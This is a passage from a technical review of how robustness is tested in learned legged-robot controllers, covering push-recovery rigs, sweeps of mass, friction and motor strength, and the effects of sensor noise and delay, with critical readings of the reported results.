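- **Reward.** Imitation gives a policy a definite posture to return to after a disturbance, while the benchmark reward mostly pays for speed.

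Rajeswaran and colleagues varied termination and starting postures in turn before their push test. Neither study tested the motor commands, the reward or the noise this way. Peng and colleagues trained versions without random starting points or without early termination, but compared them by return. For walking, the policy with both features scored 0.980, the one without random starts 0.981 and the one without early termination 0.974. A push test on the same three policies might have shown much clearer differences between them.

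### Pushing real robots

For decades, researchers tested real legged robots by shoving or kicking them, poking them with hockey sticks, or throwing yoga balls at them. To make the pushes more repeatable, Weng and colleagues borrowed a pneumatic ram from a laboratory that studies crash injuries. The ram weighs 6.4 kg, and the center of its face is 99.2 cm above the floor. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, its speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the value expected from the air pressure.

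Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, took 36 blows from the front while walking in place. It ran three controllers in turn: the manufacturer's own, a conventional model-based one, and a hybrid in which a learned policy gave commands to a conventional tracking controller. The operators raised the air pressure gradually and stopped after two falls in a row.

The model-based controller did best, withstanding an impact momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s (or N·s), close to the average for an Olympic boxer's straight punch. The hybrid controller recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The two blows were practically identical, so another factor, perhaps foot position, must have decided the outcome. The manufacturer's controller fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s.

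Weng and colleagues recorded the phase of the stride at each impact but did not try to control it. They argued that hitting every controller at one chosen phase would be unfair, since each has its own gait. That is reasonable for ranking finished controllers. But an engineer who wants to know why one controller falls would need to vary the phase deliberately, and 9 to 14 impacts per controller are too few for that.

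They also argued that testers should specify momentum instead of force. The force of a collision depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on how the robot yields. On the same robot, the ram slowed down faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one. The tester fully controls only the ram's momentum before contact.

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, by a team at Oregon State University, uses a cheaper rig. A falling weight pulls a rope tied to the Digit robot at a height of 122 cm, and a microcontroller releases the rope after a set time. The team applied forces of 79 to 214 N for 200 to 500 milliseconds in four directions, with five trials per setting. To protect the robot, they stopped testing a setting at the first fall.

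Their first learned controller failed completely at the strongest and longest backward pull. It also survived some strong sideways pulls more easily than weaker ones. The impulses ranged from 16 to 107 N·s. The largest force was about half of Digit's weight, which implies a mass of roughly 44 kg, so these impulses would change the robot's velocity by about 0.4 to 2.4 m/s.

An improved version of this controller later withstood 129 N·s, nearly five times the momentum of the hardest blow that Digit survived from the ram. The two tests used different controllers, and Digit was standing in one and stepping in the other, but duration probably explains much of the gap. The rope pulled for half a second, long enough for a policy running at 50 Hz to issue 25 commands and start a step before the pull ended. A collision is over before the robot can do much in response. Impulse alone is therefore a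 poor basis for comparing slow pulls with fast blows.

In the push-recovery challenge at the RoboCup robot soccer competition, a free-falling pendulum hits the center of mass of a robot walking on the spot. The score depends on how far the organizers pull the pendulum back and on its mass relative to the robot's. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) describes a winning run with a 5 kg pendulum released 90 cm away, more than double the result of the second-best team. The same robot, whose gait came from conventional control engineering, also withstood two consecutive hits from a 10 kg pendulum released at 40 cm. For small swings on the same length of rope, momentum is proportional to mass times distance, so each of the heavier pendulum's hits carried slightly less momentum.

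No finished standard exists for these tests. ASTM International, a standards organization, opened a work item in June 2023 titled *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). Its technical contact is Bowen Weng, who led the ram study. The work item was still under development in August 2026, according to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026).

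Chen and Weng tested the draft method on a standing Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot running its manufacturer's software. They swung a 500-gram steel ball into its body from a constant height, then measured how far the robot had shifted and turned once it settled. Even a one-meter drop would give the ball only about 2.2 kg·m/s of momentum. Such a test measures how well a robot holds its position, and is milder than one that measures whether it falls. Even when the ball, height and foot placement were the same, the ball did not always hit the same area, because the robot's body posture varied from trial to trial.

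### Humanoid trials in 2025 and 2026

Most recent measurements of humanoid push recovery come from simulation. The policy in *ADP* learned to match physical features of a reference motion as well as its style. When pushed from four directions, it recovered in 47.9% less time on average than a policy trained with AMP (Adversarial Motion Priors), which matches only the style. The real robot also recovered from repeated pushes, but this was a demonstration without measurements.

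*RecoverFormer* (2026) combines pushes with changes to the simulator. Its policy receives the last 50 time steps as input, which could help it work out what has changed. After a push of 150 N for 0.1 seconds (15 N·s), it recovered in at least 89% of trials on slippery ground or with 30 milliseconds of latency, but in only 75.5% with a 25% heavier upper body. With all three changes at once, it recovered in 99%. The paper attributes this to the policy having more evidence about its situation when several things change at once. That is possible, but the robot may also slide on a slippery floor when pushed instead of tipping over. Testing each pair of changes would help distinguish these explanations.

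*Bracing for Impact* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used model-based control rather than learning to make a simulated humanoid brace its arms against a wall. The robot recovered from pushes of up to 100 N for 0.2 seconds (20 N·s) while walking at up to 0.5 m/s. A push test on an open floor would not measure this ability.

*Evaluating Factor-Wise Auxiliary Dynamics Supervision for Latent Structure and Robustness* (Chamachot, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much the score matters. Chamachot trained several kinds of policy for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. One used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a memory from step to step. Another, DynaMITE, compressed the last eight steps into 24 numbers. Its training was meant to make those numbers predict properties such as friction and mass, but Chamachot found that they did not predict them with any accuracy.

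In the push test, the robot walked for 30 steps of the control loop (0.6 seconds), received a push of 1 to 8 m/s in a random direction and had 40 more steps to recover. Chamachot counted it as recovered when its velocity tracking error, the mismatch between commanded and actual motion, fell below 1.5. Each figure below covers five trained policies and 50 episodes per policy:

| Push | Steps to recover, DynaMITE | Steps to recover, LSTM | Peak error, DynaMITE | Peak error, LSTM |
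|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5.6 | 9.2 | 3.96 | 3.05 |
| 3 m/s | 6.0 | 20.6 | 4.36 | 3.78 |
| 6 m/s | 6.1 | 19.5 | 6.74 | 6.41 |
| 8 m/s | 6.2 | 19.6 | 8.45 | 8.22 |

DynaMITE appears to recover about three times faster than the LSTM at most push sizes, but the LSTM had the lower peak error at every size. The LSTM also had a much better reward after the push, −3.2 to −4.8 compared with −9.5 to −9.8 for DynaMITE (rewards in this study are always negative, and higher is better). Chamachot therefore declined to call DynaMITE's result better recovery.

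Another reason to doubt DynaMITE's quick recoveries is that some of them could be falls. Six steps last only 0.12 seconds. If the error is in meters per second, a drop from 8.45 to 1.5 in that time requires braking at more than five times the acceleration due to gravity. Feet on ordinary ground can provide roughly one times that acceleration, so a robot seems unlikely to brake this hard while staying upright. Episodes in this study did not end at a fall, and a robot lying still has a speed error equal to the speed it was told to walk, which may well be below the threshold. Falls would also fit DynaMITE's poor reward. A count of falls would show whether any were recorded as recoveries.

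A separate test measured reward over whole episodes in which friction and other properties also varied. Without pushes, the LSTM scored higher than DynaMITE (−3.58 versus −4.37). DynaMITE scored slightly higher with pushes of 3 to 5 m/s (−4.63 versus −4.70) and led by more at 5 to 8 m/s (−4.78 versus −5.09). The ranking seems to reverse under pushes, but the evidence is weak, since only 3 of the study's 42 comparisons under changed conditions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

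### What a fixed push schedule can show

A fixed schedule of pushes is useful for exposing large weaknesses and comparing controllers under the same conditions. A fall proves that a controller can fail under that push, but a recovery is much weaker evidence that it is reliable, particularly when there are few trials. If a robot survives five out of five pushes, its true chance of falling could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 5% takes 59 trials without a fall.

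Comparisons of average scores have the same problem. With 30 trials, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard method that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, gives a margin of about ±0.25. Chen and Weng reduce the number of real trials needed by using simulators to bet on each real outcome before it happens. If a simulator is wrong, the interval is wider but still valid. In tests with up to 30 samples, their intervals were on average about 32% narrower than those of comparable methods.

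Two laboratories can also get slightly different results from the same schedule. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) proposes that both round their results to the same fixed set of intervals. Wider intervals make the laboratories more likely to report the same number, but rounding adds an error of up to half an interval's width.

Repeating a schedule of pushes doesn't test pushes outside it. Eight directions, three contact points, ten phases of the stride and five impulses make 1,200 combinations, or 70,800 trials at 59 per combination. That many trials is practical in simulation but impractical on a robot that may break when it falls. Even in simulation, an adversary that learns when and where to push can find falls that a fixed schedule misses.

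Developers can also train a controller on pushes like those in the test. The Oregon State team trained its first learned controller with pushes of 200 to 800 N that lasted only 20 milliseconds each. Despite the large forces, the strongest push delivered just 16 N·s, about the same as the weakest pull in the test. The team then trained a new version with pushes of 20 to 200 N along each axis, lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds, which was close to the test's own range, and this version passed every trial.

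It also withstood 258 N for 500 milliseconds in all four directions, which was the rig's maximum and more than it had trained with along any one axis. The improvement was therefore real and extended somewhat beyond the training range, although the team had also changed how long each walking command lasted. But the new trials used the same rope, tied at the same height, on a robot that was standing still, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle a sharp blow to the shoulder mid-stride.

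## Sweeps of mass, friction and motor strength

Unlike a brief push, a heavy load, a slippery floor or a weak motor affects every step the robot takes. Researchers usually test robustness to these lasting changes with a *parameter sweep*. They freeze the policy, change one or two simulator parameters, run a batch of episodes at each setting and plot the mean return or success rate as a curve for one parameter or a grid for two.

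Varying one parameter at a time takes fewer tests than running a full grid. *PRISM* (2026), which tests a network design on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, does this for friction, the mass of the robot's parts and the weight of a backpack. But this approach cannot find a failure that occurs only when a heavy load and a slippery floor coincide. The error bars in *PRISM* come from repeated tests of the same trained policies, so they leave out differences between training runs.

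### Why a gait stops working

A foot grips the ground only while the horizontal force on it is less than the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the vertical force. If the force acts along a straight leg and the hip is at height $h$, the foot can land at most $\mu h$ ahead of the hip without slipping. For a hip height of 0.65 m, that is 39 cm at $\mu = 0.6$ but only 16 cm at $\mu = 0.25$. A policy that learned long strides on a high-friction floor will therefore slip on a slippery one. Extra friction can also trip the robot, because a foot that used to slide harmlessly may catch.

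Extra mass changes the robot's posture. If a policy sets target angles, as in *DeepMimic*, each joint behaves like a spring. If the knee has a stiffness of 25 newton-meters per radian and the leg carries an extra 5 kg that acts 10 cm from the knee, the knee bends about 11 degrees further unless the policy changes its target. The body sinks, and the swinging foot may hit the ground early.

Weak motors have much the same effect as extra weight. If every part of a robot becomes 25% heavier, it moves as the normal robot would with motors at 80% strength, apart from effects such as friction in the joints.

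Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested TRON 1, a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, with a heavy load and on a slippery floor. During training, they varied the payload from −1 to 3 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.2. They then ran the policy in a different simulator for 1,000 seconds, with a new velocity command every 10 seconds. With a 15 kg load, the robot soon toppled backward and completed only 3% of the 10-second segments. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, it completed 54%. On the real robot, the policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface.

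The backward falls resulted from the gait rather than a lack of torque, the cause Dai and colleagues gave. A policy that they had adapted to the load used slightly less torque on average (28 N·m compared with 31) and still completed 97% of the segments in simulation. Another policy, trained for an estimated friction of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, completed none of the segments on the slippery floor.

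Scores also depended on the definition of success. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kg learned to walk on its knees, which kept it stable. Dai and colleagues scored it 0% because the task was upright walking, but it might have scored highly on a test that counted only falls.

### Inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues ran the best-known early study of this kind. It covered Hopper, HalfCheetah and four simpler control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each environment had three versions:

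- **Deterministic (D):** every parameter keeps its default value.
- **Random (R):** at the start of each episode, the simulator draws every parameter from an interval around the default.
- **Extreme (E):** the simulator draws every parameter from two intervals on either side of the Random one.

These were the ranges for the two running robots:

| Robot and parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
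| Hopper, power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Both, torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Both, friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Power is a multiplier on the motor forces. Friction is sliding friction in the joints, not under the feet. In the Extreme version, all three parameters are outside their Random ranges at once, so a dense torso can occur with weak motors but never on an otherwise normal robot.

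Packer and colleagues trained most policies for 15,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000 and repeated the whole experiment five times. For the running robots, success meant reaching the 20-meter goal. If $S_{XY}$ is the success rate of a policy trained in version $X$ and tested in version $Y$, their three scores are

$$\text{Default} = S_{DD}, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = S_{RR}, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{DR}\, S_{DE}\, S_{RE}}$$

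*Interpolation* thus measures success in conditions like those in training, and *extrapolation* measures success outside them.

On Hopper, PPO scored 85.5% for default, 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. The 39.7% comes from policies trained on the Random version, so it reflects how hard it was to learn one gait for the whole range, and the three scores do not show the decline of a single frozen policy. The 10.4% is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low values. For example, success rates of 40%, 5% and 5% have a geometric mean of 10% but an ordinary mean of 16.7%.

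HalfCheetah coped much better with variation in training. PPO scored 96.6% for default and 95.0% for interpolation, but only 38.5% for extrapolation. In videos, the HalfCheetah leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides when its policy had been trained on the Random or Extreme version. It was slower but could recover after landing on its face.

The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that policies trained in the Deterministic version would struggle in the Random one and fail in the Extreme one. The size of the drop in performance therefore partly reflects this choice, and it is weak evidence of how often a realistic change would make a robot fall. Comparisons between algorithms are more informative because the ranges were the same for all of them.

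More extreme settings were sometimes easier. In MountainCar, where the policy pushes a car up a hill, PPO scored 84.1% on interpolation and 90.2% on extrapolation. Many of the Extreme settings combined a strong push with a light car, which made the task easier.

### What the averages hide

The study compared PPO and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm) with two methods designed for changing conditions. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² uses a network with memory that is meant to work out the current conditions as it goes. Both need a standard algorithm underneath. These are the average success rates over all six environments, with a memoryless network for every method except RL²:

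| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL²-A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL²-PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better than the specialized ones. This is true of the specialized methods as a group, mainly because RL² was hard to train and EPOpt-A2C rarely learned even the fixed task. But EPOpt-PPO had the highest averages for default and interpolation, and only A2C beat it on extrapolation.

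A2C owes its lead in extrapolation to the four problems without legs. On the two running robots, EPOpt-PPO was clearly ahead:

| Method | Hopper, interpolation | Hopper, extrapolation | HalfCheetah, interpolation | HalfCheetah, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 11.0% | 1.6% | 92.0% | 40.5% |
| PPO | 39.7% | 10.4% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 80.8% | 21.4% | 99.3% | 53.4% |

The averages can also overstate EPOpt's advantage. Its mean extrapolation score was 10.9 points higher than PPO's, but PPO scored zero on the Pendulum task. Without Pendulum, the difference shrinks to 2.1 points.

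The Hopper result is also less certain than it appears in the table. EPOpt-PPO's default success rate on Hopper was 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points over five runs. Three runs that nearly always succeeded and two that always failed would give roughly these figures. EPOpt may therefore produce a more robust Hopper controller when training works, but also make training more likely to fail.

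### Robustness by distance from the nominal environment

An extrapolation score combines mild and severe changes in one number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, kept them apart. They built a square grid of simulators with different masses and frictions, placed the nominal environment at the center $(c,c)$, and found the lowest mean return at each distance $\rho$ from it:

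$$\rho\text{-robustness}(\pi) = \min_{\max(|i-c|,\,|j-c|)\,=\,\rho} \bar{R}(\pi, P_{ij})$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the simulator in row $i$ and column $j$. Radius 0 is the nominal environment, radius 1 is the ring of eight cells around it, and radius 5 is a ring of 40 cells. Each score covers only its own ring, so the worst-case return over the grid is the lowest ring score.

Their training method, PPO-PGDLC, modifies PPO's critic. For each state the robot reaches, it searches a small box of nearby states, of size $\epsilon$, for the one with the lowest estimated value and trains the policy as if the robot had landed there. A second setting, $\lambda$, controls a penalty on the critic for estimates that change steeply between neighboring states. A function whose steepness has a fixed limit is called Lipschitz continuous, hence the title.

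For Ant, Chen and colleagues trained in the nominal environment only, with four random seeds per setting. They then multiplied the masses and frictions by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 on an 11 × 11 grid. The table compares PPO with one of the best versions of the new method, $\epsilon = 0.003$:

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6,340 | 6,221 | 5,537 | 4,993 | 4,422 | 4,005 |
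| PPO-PGDLC | 6,985 | 6,886 | 6,263 | 5,539 | 4,795 | 4,223 |

With the best of its five $\epsilon$ settings, PPO-PGDLC scored higher than PPO at every radius, but its lead shrank from 645 points at the center to 219 at the edge. At the edge, PPO kept 63% of its nominal return and PPO-PGDLC kept 60%, so the advantage looks more like a better gait overall than a greater tolerance for change. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, PPO-PGDLC did worse than PPO at every radius, so comparing its best setting with a single version of PPO favors PPO-PGDLC.

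The second robot was a simulated Unitree Go2. Chen and colleagues multiplied friction by 0.4 to 2.5 and raised or lowered the torso's mass by up to 4.5 kg. They ran 25 episodes for each combination of friction and mass on a 7 × 7 grid. They tested trotting, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together, and bounding, in which the front and back pairs alternate.

| Gait and method | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
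|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding, PPO | 11.29 | 11.17 | 10.52 | 9.04 |
| Bounding, λ = 0.001 | 14.19 | 13.61 | 11.56 | 3.08 |
| Bounding, λ = 0.01 | 13.47 | 12.37 | 10.83 | 9.09 |
| Trotting, PPO | 15.21 | 14.84 | 13.96 | 12.38 |
| Trotting, λ = 0.00005 | 15.82 | 15.62 | 14.35 | 11.15 |

For bounding, $\lambda = 0.001$ gave the best scores up to radius 2 but the worst at radius 3. For trotting, all four values of $\lambda$ they tried did worse than PPO at radius 3. The best value differed between the gaits, so a developer would need to tune $\lambda$ for each task.

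The hardware results were mixed too. A real Go2 trotted at three commanded speeds with either 2 or 4 kg of added mass. The new method produced smoother actions than PPO in all six tests but followed the commanded speed more closely in only three.

### Heavier loads on current robots

In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similarly sharp drop in success in a much larger sweep. They increased the 5.6 kg torso of a simulated four-legged robot to up to three times its normal mass and tested the robot on five types of terrain, with 1,024 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if the robot covered 10 meters in 15 seconds without falling. All the policies had trained on flat ground with at most 3 kg added to the torso, which brought it to about 1.5 times its normal mass.

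The comparison included plain PPO and three methods that help a policy adjust. RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation) infers the current conditions from the last 25 observations. RL2AC adds an adaptive controller that corrects the joint torques. CARO estimates the mismatch between the commanded torques and those that a simple model of the robot would need for the observed motion, and gives this estimate to the policy. These are the success rates for the two heaviest torsos, averaged over the terrains:

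| Method | 2.5 times normal mass | 3 times normal mass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| RL2AC | 44.9% | 0.2% |
| RMA | 84.6% | 36.4% |
| CARO | 87.4% | 64.5% |

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, RMA and CARO looked almost equally good up to 2.5 times the normal mass, and the difference between them became clear only at higher masses. Success also requires an average speed of 0.67 m/s, so a robot that slowed down to carry its load safely could still fail.

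They then added weight to a real DeepRobotics Lite3, 0.5 kg at a time. The plain policy fell at 6.5 kg, while the CARO policy still walked with 8.5 kg.

Loads beyond the training range do not always cause falls. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a real four-legged robot carried 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kg at commanded speeds of up to 2 m/s without falling in six runs, although it had trained with at most about 1.7 kg of added mass. Six runs are too few to show that falls are rare.

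How well a policy handles a change in motor strength depends on the motor strength it trained with. In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), policies trained with healthy motors had survival rates of 57% to 70% when the motors were weakened, while those trained with weakened motors survived every test with healthy ones.

### What sweeps miss

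A sweep tests only the parameters that researchers choose to vary. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, while varying friction, masses, motor properties and other parameters. The policy succeeded in 94.1% of episodes within the training ranges and in 89.5% when they widened the ranges by 10%. It seems robust from these results.

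They then added a spring to every joint, a kind of stiffness absent from training, and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. Of three separately trained policies, two collapsed and the third made no forward progress. A change of simulator was partly responsible, since these policies averaged only 0.42 m/s in the new simulator even without the springs. A method that Cha and colleagues designed for unexpected changes did better, but it also slowed, from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s.

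A sweep can leave out an ordinary parameter that matters, such as joint friction. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* reports that the Bolt robot's policy depended on an accurate model of joint friction. Without one, the real robot collapsed as soon as the policy was switched on. A sweep of ground friction would not have revealed this problem.

Even several sweeps do not always explain why a policy fails on a real robot. Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025), in *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, compared ways of training one policy for many four-legged robots. One method, URMA, was among the more robust in simulated sweeps of pushing force, friction and body mass. On a real ANYmal, a robot weighing about 50 kg, the URMA policy could stand but not keep walking, and a modified version walked unsteadily. Rytz and colleagues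 concluded that training must vary the joint gains, which set how strongly each joint pulls toward its target. But URMA had also done fairly well in a simulated sweep of those gains, so the real robot may have differed from the simulation in some other way.

Most sweeps also keep each parameter constant throughout an episode, which gives a policy with memory time to adjust. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues doubled the torso's mass while the robot was walking at 0.8 m/s. RMA, the second-best method in the sweep of constant masses, had the largest initial drop in speed and the widest spread between runs. Its average speed error afterward was still lower than plain PPO's, so it had more trouble with the sudden change than with the added mass itself.

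Motors can also fail partway through a walk. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) prepares a policy for this by weakening a random joint at a random moment in each training episode and keeping it weak until the episode ends. The same procedure would work as a stress test, particularly if the tester recorded the phase of the stride when the joint weakened. The policy has some time to respond if a knee weakens while its foot is in the air, but may not if that knee is supporting the whole robot.

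## Sensor noise, sensor failure and delay

A policy can fail on the same body and floor it trained with if its sensor readings are wrong or late. Testers can check for this by adding a few lines of code between the simulator and the policy, without changing the simulated physics.

### Six faults and how to inject them

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated tasks with optional faults. The suite covers every fault in the table except constant bias. Here $o_t$ is the true reading at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the policy's command.

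| Fault | What arrives | How the tester injects it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | $o_t + \varepsilon_t$ | Draw a new error at every step, usually from a Gaussian |
| Bias | $o_t + b$ | Draw one error and keep it for the whole episode |
| Dropout | 0 | With probability $p$, replace a reading with zero for $n$ steps |
| Stuck sensor | An old reading | With probability $p$, repeat the last reading for $n$ steps |
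| Observation delay | $o_{t-k}$ | Hold each reading in a queue for $k$ steps |
| Actuation latency | $a_{t-k}$, at the motors | Hold each command in a queue for $k$ steps |

Real delays are rarely a whole number of steps, so *QuadKAN* (2025) mixes two stored readings. For a 25-millisecond delay with 20-millisecond steps, the mix is three parts the reading from one step ago and one part the reading from two steps ago.

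Realistic noise levels differ greatly between sensors. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) trains with errors of up to 0.01 radians on joint positions but up to 1.5 radians per second on joint velocities. Adding the same amount of noise to every input may therefore barely disturb some inputs and overwhelm others.

Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators stop the clock while the policy computes its next action. A physical robot keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. On a four-legged robot with an arm, *SLIM* (2025) measured delays of about 3 ms to read the motor sensors, 5 ms to run the walking policy and 30 to 40 ms to get a camera image.

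### Why delay destabilizes a gait

When a movement repeats $f$ times per second, a delay of $\tau$ seconds makes each correction late by a fixed fraction of the cycle. In degrees, this *phase lag* is

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \, f \tau$$

At a stride frequency of 2 Hz, a 40 ms delay produces a lag of $360 \times 2 \times 0.04 = 28.8$ degrees, or 8% of the stride.

Suppose a joint swings as $x = A \sin \omega t$, with $\omega = 2\pi f$, and the controller pulls it toward the center like a spring of stiffness $k$. With the delay, the force is

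$$-k\,x(t-\tau) = -k\cos\varphi \; x(t) + \frac{k \sin\varphi}{\omega}\,\dot{x}(t)$$

The first term still pulls toward the center, at 88% of full strength. The second pushes in the direction of motion, peaking at 48% of the spring's full force, so it adds energy on every swing. The swings grow unless friction or damping removes that energy just as fast.

The same delay takes up a larger fraction of the cycle in faster movements. At 6.25 Hz, a 40 ms delay is a quarter of a cycle, so the force has no restoring component and only adds energy. A controller may therefore maintain a smooth stride but make a stumble worse by correcting quickly.

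A robot that is tipping over also keeps falling during the delay. In the point-mass model from the push tests, with the mass 0.9 m above its support, a deviation grows by about 14% in 40 ms.

One remedy for delay is to split the control loop so that the fastest corrections use the freshest readings. The four-legged Minitaur in *Sim-to-Real* (2018) had a simple position controller next to the motors with a latency of 3 ms, while the learned policy ran on another computer with a latency of 15 to 19 ms. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a similar split for a simulated humanoid whose controller ran partly on a remote server. Moving the urgent feedback onto the robot raised the longest constant delay it could tolerate from 3 to 25 ms for walking and from 40 to 90 ms for balancing.

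### Past actions restore the Markov property

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume the *Markov property*, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the policy sees only the old state $s_{t-\Delta}$, so two robots with identical readings can be in quite different postures if their latest commands differed. As *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out, the policy's next observation then depends on more than its current observation and action.

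The standard repair adds the missing commands to the policy's input:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\; a_{t-\Delta},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

Because $x_t$ contains the last known state and every command since, it determines the probability distribution over the robot's present state, so the delayed problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this result to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) states that the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one, so standard algorithms can train that policy without modification.

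In Hopper, a 40 ms delay lasts five steps. Adding five past commands, each with three torques, to the policy's input would increase it from 11 numbers to 26.

Even with this repair, the best delayed policy can still be worse than the best undelayed one, because $x_t$ contains no information about a push that landed 20 ms ago. The input also has to include enough past commands. If delays vary, these must span at least the longest possible observation and action delays combined, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020).

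Past observations can serve a similar purpose. In simulations for *RealAnt* (2020), a cheap four-legged robot, TD3 coped with a delay of 10 steps (500 ms) in the measured body position and orientation when its input included observations more than 10 steps old. It trained with that delay, so the result doesn't show how a finished policy handles a delay it wasn't trained with.

### A controller that reads no sensors

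If a policy falls when a sensor becomes noisy, it may have needed that sensor for balance, or it may have come to depend on it unnecessarily. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, investigated this with a controller that ignores the robot's state. Each joint follows its own oscillator:

$$q_i = b_i + a_i \sin(\theta_i + \varphi_i)$$

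The target position $q_i$ of joint $i$ depends on an amplitude $a_i$, an offset $b_i$ and a phase shift $\varphi_i$, which sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The angle $\theta_i$ grows at a rate $\omega_{\text{swing}}$ while the sine is positive and $\omega_{\text{stance}}$ otherwise. All joints share these two frequencies. The Hopper controller has no offsets and only seven adjustable numbers. Their values were found with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries different values and compares the returns.

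A spring-like controller at each joint then turned the target positions into torques, using the joint's position and velocity. The system as a whole therefore used feedback, but the sensor tests affected only the observations sent to the learned policies.

Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with SAC, PPO, DDPG and ARS (Augmented Random Search, which finds linear policies by random search). They trained the learned policies for one million steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. These are the mean returns without any faults:

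| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard errors, so one may be a copying mistake. SAC was the best algorithm overall, although DDPG did slightly better on HalfCheetah and the oscillators did best on Swimmer. The oscillators' gaits were modest, since a Hopper that stays upright for a whole episode needs to average only 0.24 m/s to score 1,241.

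The researchers then froze the policies and disturbed only the first number in the observation, which for Hopper and Walker2d is the height of the torso. They tested several things:

- Gaussian noise of increasing size.
- A "Type I" failure, in which the sensor always reads zero.
- A "Type II" failure, in which it always reads five.
- Pushes of 5 N in random directions, with a 5% chance at each step, or about 50 per episode. These did not involve the sensor.

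SAC's performance dropped quickly with noise and sensor failure. The other learned policies also got worse, but PPO and ARS degraded least. The sensor faults did not affect the oscillators because they never received the faulty reading, but the pushes did reduce their score. If each push lasted one 8-millisecond step, it delivered only 0.04 N·s, so the oscillators' general tolerance of pushes is largely untested.

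Both types of sensor failure are severe for Hopper. Its episodes end when the torso sinks to 0.7 m, so a policy never has to act on a height of zero during training.

Raffin and colleagues then trained SAC with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.2) on the first sensor. The new policies were much less sensitive to faults in that sensor, which suggests that they had learned to ignore it. Since the oscillators also worked without it, the researchers concluded that the sensor was not essential and that SAC trained without the noise had become sensitive to an uninformative input.

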